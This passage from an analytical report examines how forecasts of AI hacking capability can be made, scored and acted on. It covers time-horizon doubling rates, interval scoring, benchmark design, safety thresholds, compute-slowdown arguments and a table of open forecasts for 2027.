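Someone who quotes only the middle row gives a planner no reason to prepare for a four-hour horizon within a year. A central rate can also understate the average outcome. If doubling times of 3 and 8 months are equally likely, their average of 5.5 months implies growth of 4.5 times in a year. But the average of the two growth factors is 9.4, because the fast case raises the average far more than the slow case lowers it.

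This interval would have been a clear improvement on a single figure of 42 minutes, but still far too low to cover the jump in spring 2026. Six and a half months after Sonnet 4.5, it runs from 28 to 72 minutes. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more. If success falls with task length as in the earlier invented example, a model with a 72-minute horizon would have about a 3 in 1,000 chance of doing that. The interval allows for uncertainty about steady growth but not for a sudden jump, so a forecaster has to add an allowance for one separately. Even allowing for a model seven months ahead of the fastest trend gives only six hours.

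Scoring shows whether a forecaster's intervals are too narrow. Pimpale and colleagues published three 95% intervals for when models would reach a strong score:

| Target | Central date | 95% interval | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-Bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | By April 2026 |
| Expert level on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | By the end of 2025 |
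| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | February 2026 |

Two of the three intervals contained the result, but the one for RE-Bench is nearly eight years wide, so it was easy to get right.

A standard scoring rule accounts for both width and accuracy. For a 95% interval, the score is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower is better. The Cybench interval was 36 months wide and missed by two months, so it scores 36 + 80 = 116. If it had started six months earlier, in October 2025, it would have been 42 months wide and scored 42. The extra six months would have lowered the score by 74 points, but would have raised it by six if the original interval had contained the result.

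The main drawback of intervals is that readers find them less useful. A minister who asks how fast AI hacking is improving may not find "between 3 and 16 times a year" a helpful answer.

### What test builders can do

Forecasters can extend a trend only for as long as someone can measure it. Test builders should therefore keep some tasks that no current model can solve, which AISI did not have enough of when Mythos Preview arrived. They should also include a range of easier tasks, because a test made up entirely of unsolved ones is not much use. Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which few models do well, because a large gain in ability barely changes a score near zero.

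It also helps to build tests from recent material that the models cannot have seen. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so without OpenAI's rebuilt version, nobody could have used that test to measure its successor's progress. Builders have to keep replacing the material, because it stops being new when the next model is trained. They can keep the tasks secret for longer, but then outsiders can't check them.

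Testers should report results with and without a tight token cap. With a larger budget, AISI found a horizon seven times as long. That difference equals 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at AISI's February rate. Someone who forecasts from the capped figure alone could be more than a year late in predicting what a well-funded attacker can do, even with the right growth rate.

Finally, builders can write down when they expect AI to solve their test. AISI could have published the date by which it gave the Zero Energy range an even chance of being solved. This would have taken almost no effort, and readers could have measured how far off the forecast was. Instead, the only record of what the designers expected is two vague recollections. Publishing a date would not have made the range last longer or improved the designers' judgement.

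### Acting before a threshold

Governments and companies can't wait until a forecast proves right, because preparations take time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how several developers allow for this by setting thresholds that each trigger safeguards well before the risk becomes intolerable. For example, OpenAI's high level, which comes before its critical level, covers a model that can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets".

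OpenAI first treated a model as high risk in February 2026 and declared one critical in September, so the lower threshold gave about seven months' warning. The Hugging Face break-in happened five months into that period. An early threshold helps only if the safeguards it triggers also cover the company's own tests.

An agency can work out a safety margin from the growth rate. Suppose it considers an eight-hour time horizon dangerous and needs six months to prepare. If the horizon might double every three months, it could grow fourfold in that time, so the agency should start preparing when the horizon reaches two hours. On AISI's February trend, the capped horizon would have reached two hours in about November 2026, seven months after Mythos Preview.

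The margin also has to allow for elicitation. If a larger token budget makes the horizon seven times longer, the agency should act when the horizon on the capped test reaches 17 minutes, which is two hours divided by seven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a measured horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025. An agency using this rule would have begun preparing that autumn and been nearly ready when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The rule relies on hindsight, because AISI published the sevenfold figure only later, but a cautious agency could have assumed that the capped test understated the horizon by some amount.

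Such a low trigger often fires early. If the horizon had doubled every eight months instead of every three, it would have taken 16 months to reach the dangerous level, and the preparations would have been ready ten months before they were needed. That may be acceptable for faster security updates, which are worth having anyway, but less so for restrictions on who may use a model.

Statistical warning signs also produce false alarms. In tests on simulated data, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If the pace really doubles in one period out of five and the method always detects it, only 40% of its alarms will be real. An alarm would therefore justify running more tests, but not an expensive response.

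The thresholds are also vague. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers have no shared definition of "significant" help to an attacker, or of a well-protected target. Without shared definitions, it is unclear how much margin a developer has left before reaching a threshold.

### The risk of overcorrecting

A forecaster who has been too low may be tempted to raise every later forecast by the size of the last miss. The 2025 survey, scored by Epoch AI, shows what can go wrong. Adding the Cybench miss of 1.03 log-odds to the other median forecasts gives:

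| Test | Original forecast | "Corrected" forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 60% | 81% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 65% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 88% | 95% | 80.9% |

The correction slightly improves one forecast, ruins a nearly perfect one and makes an overshoot worse. Correcting for a known cause, such as an outdated baseline or a tight token cap, is safer than correcting just because earlier forecasts were wrong.

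Progress might also slow down. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that time horizons have grown steadily because computing power has. In their model, the horizon Y depends on the computing power used in training, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(A · C).

Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power, E. Under a standard economic model of how research produces ideas, the growth rate of A settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of E. If C and E grow together, both routes to a longer horizon depend on the same thing. Whitfill and colleagues combine this with the steady growth of horizons and computing power from 2019 to 2025, and conclude that

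growth rate of Y = c × growth rate of computing power,

where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate of computing power would therefore double the doubling time. Applied to hacking, a 4.7-month doubling time would become 9.4 months, and yearly growth would fall from 5.9 times to 2.4. That is below the bottom of the 3-to-8-month interval, so even an interval that was too low for 2026 could be too high for a later year.

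Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. On those projections, it would be 2033 before AI could complete half of the software tasks that take people a month, four years later than the simple trend implies. The delay for completing 80% of such tasks is longer, at seven years, because models would be further from that level when the slowdown began.

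As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. More computing power lengthened the horizon at a similar rate in both, though the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They don't consider this decisive. They also assume that computing power limits progress, rather than researchers' work. If AI systems can do much of the research themselves, algorithms could improve faster even while spending slows.

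The argument is a good reason to widen forecasts for 2029 and beyond, but it gives little reason to lower forecasts for 2027, because on these projections the slowdown will not have started by then.

### Forecasts still open

Several forecasts made before December 2026 are for dates that have not yet arrived. The two with the clearest numbers are about software rather than hacking, but METR's time horizon is the best-measured of the metrics related to AISI's.

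| Forecaster | Prediction | What would count as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, Planned Obsolescence | 50% software horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 (20th percentile 15 hours, 80th about 40) | Above 40 hours, too low; below 15, too high |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 80% software horizon at the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters) or 3 (public) | Six hours or more would put all three at least 0.78 doublings too low |
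| Dean | Hacking horizon of 24 hours in April 2027 and 400 hours in August | AI failing more than half of the tasks that take a top team that long |
| Dean | China steals the leading US company's best model in early 2027 | No such theft by the middle of 2027 |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027 | An undisputed case would count against it, but not refute it |
| NCSC, December 2026 | Open-weight models likely to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027 | Arrival before January 2027, too late a forecast; none by December, too early |

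Cotra's interval is a good example of the practice. The best 50% horizon when she wrote was 4 hours and 49 minutes, so her range implies a doubling time between 3.9 and 7.3 months. She gives a 40% chance that the result will fall outside the range, so one miss would prove little. She also notes that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour horizon accurately, so the forecast may be hard to score. Her other main benchmark forecast, a score of 169 on Epoch AI's general index, is almost purely an extrapolation of the trend, which was at 154 and rising by 15.5 points a year.

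The Forecasting Research Institute opened its panel survey on 20 April, and METR added Mythos Preview to its own results on 8 May, towards the end of the survey. Comparing answers from before and after 8 May would show how far people update on a single strong model.

Nobody yet has a test that can properly score Dean's forecasts for 2027. Such a test would need tasks that keep a team of five busy for days or weeks. The theft could also happen without the public finding out, although in the scenario the US government learns of it within a month.

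The NCSC's open-weight forecast should be easier to judge. Lyptus Research found that the open-weight model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the best closed models, according to *Import AI 452*. If the same lag applied from GPT-6 Astra's release, open-weight models would catch up with it in late February 2027. A sensible test would be whether an open-weight model can solve Zero Energy under the conditions AISI used for Astra.

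AI Digest and the AI Futures Project also ran a new survey on 2026, covering benchmark scores, revenues, the help AI gives people and public opinion. It closed on 25 January, ten weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so any hacking forecasts in it are a fair test of whether people who had just seen the Cybench result expected another jump. If they missed a benchmark score by more than 1.03 in log-odds, they did worse than the year before.
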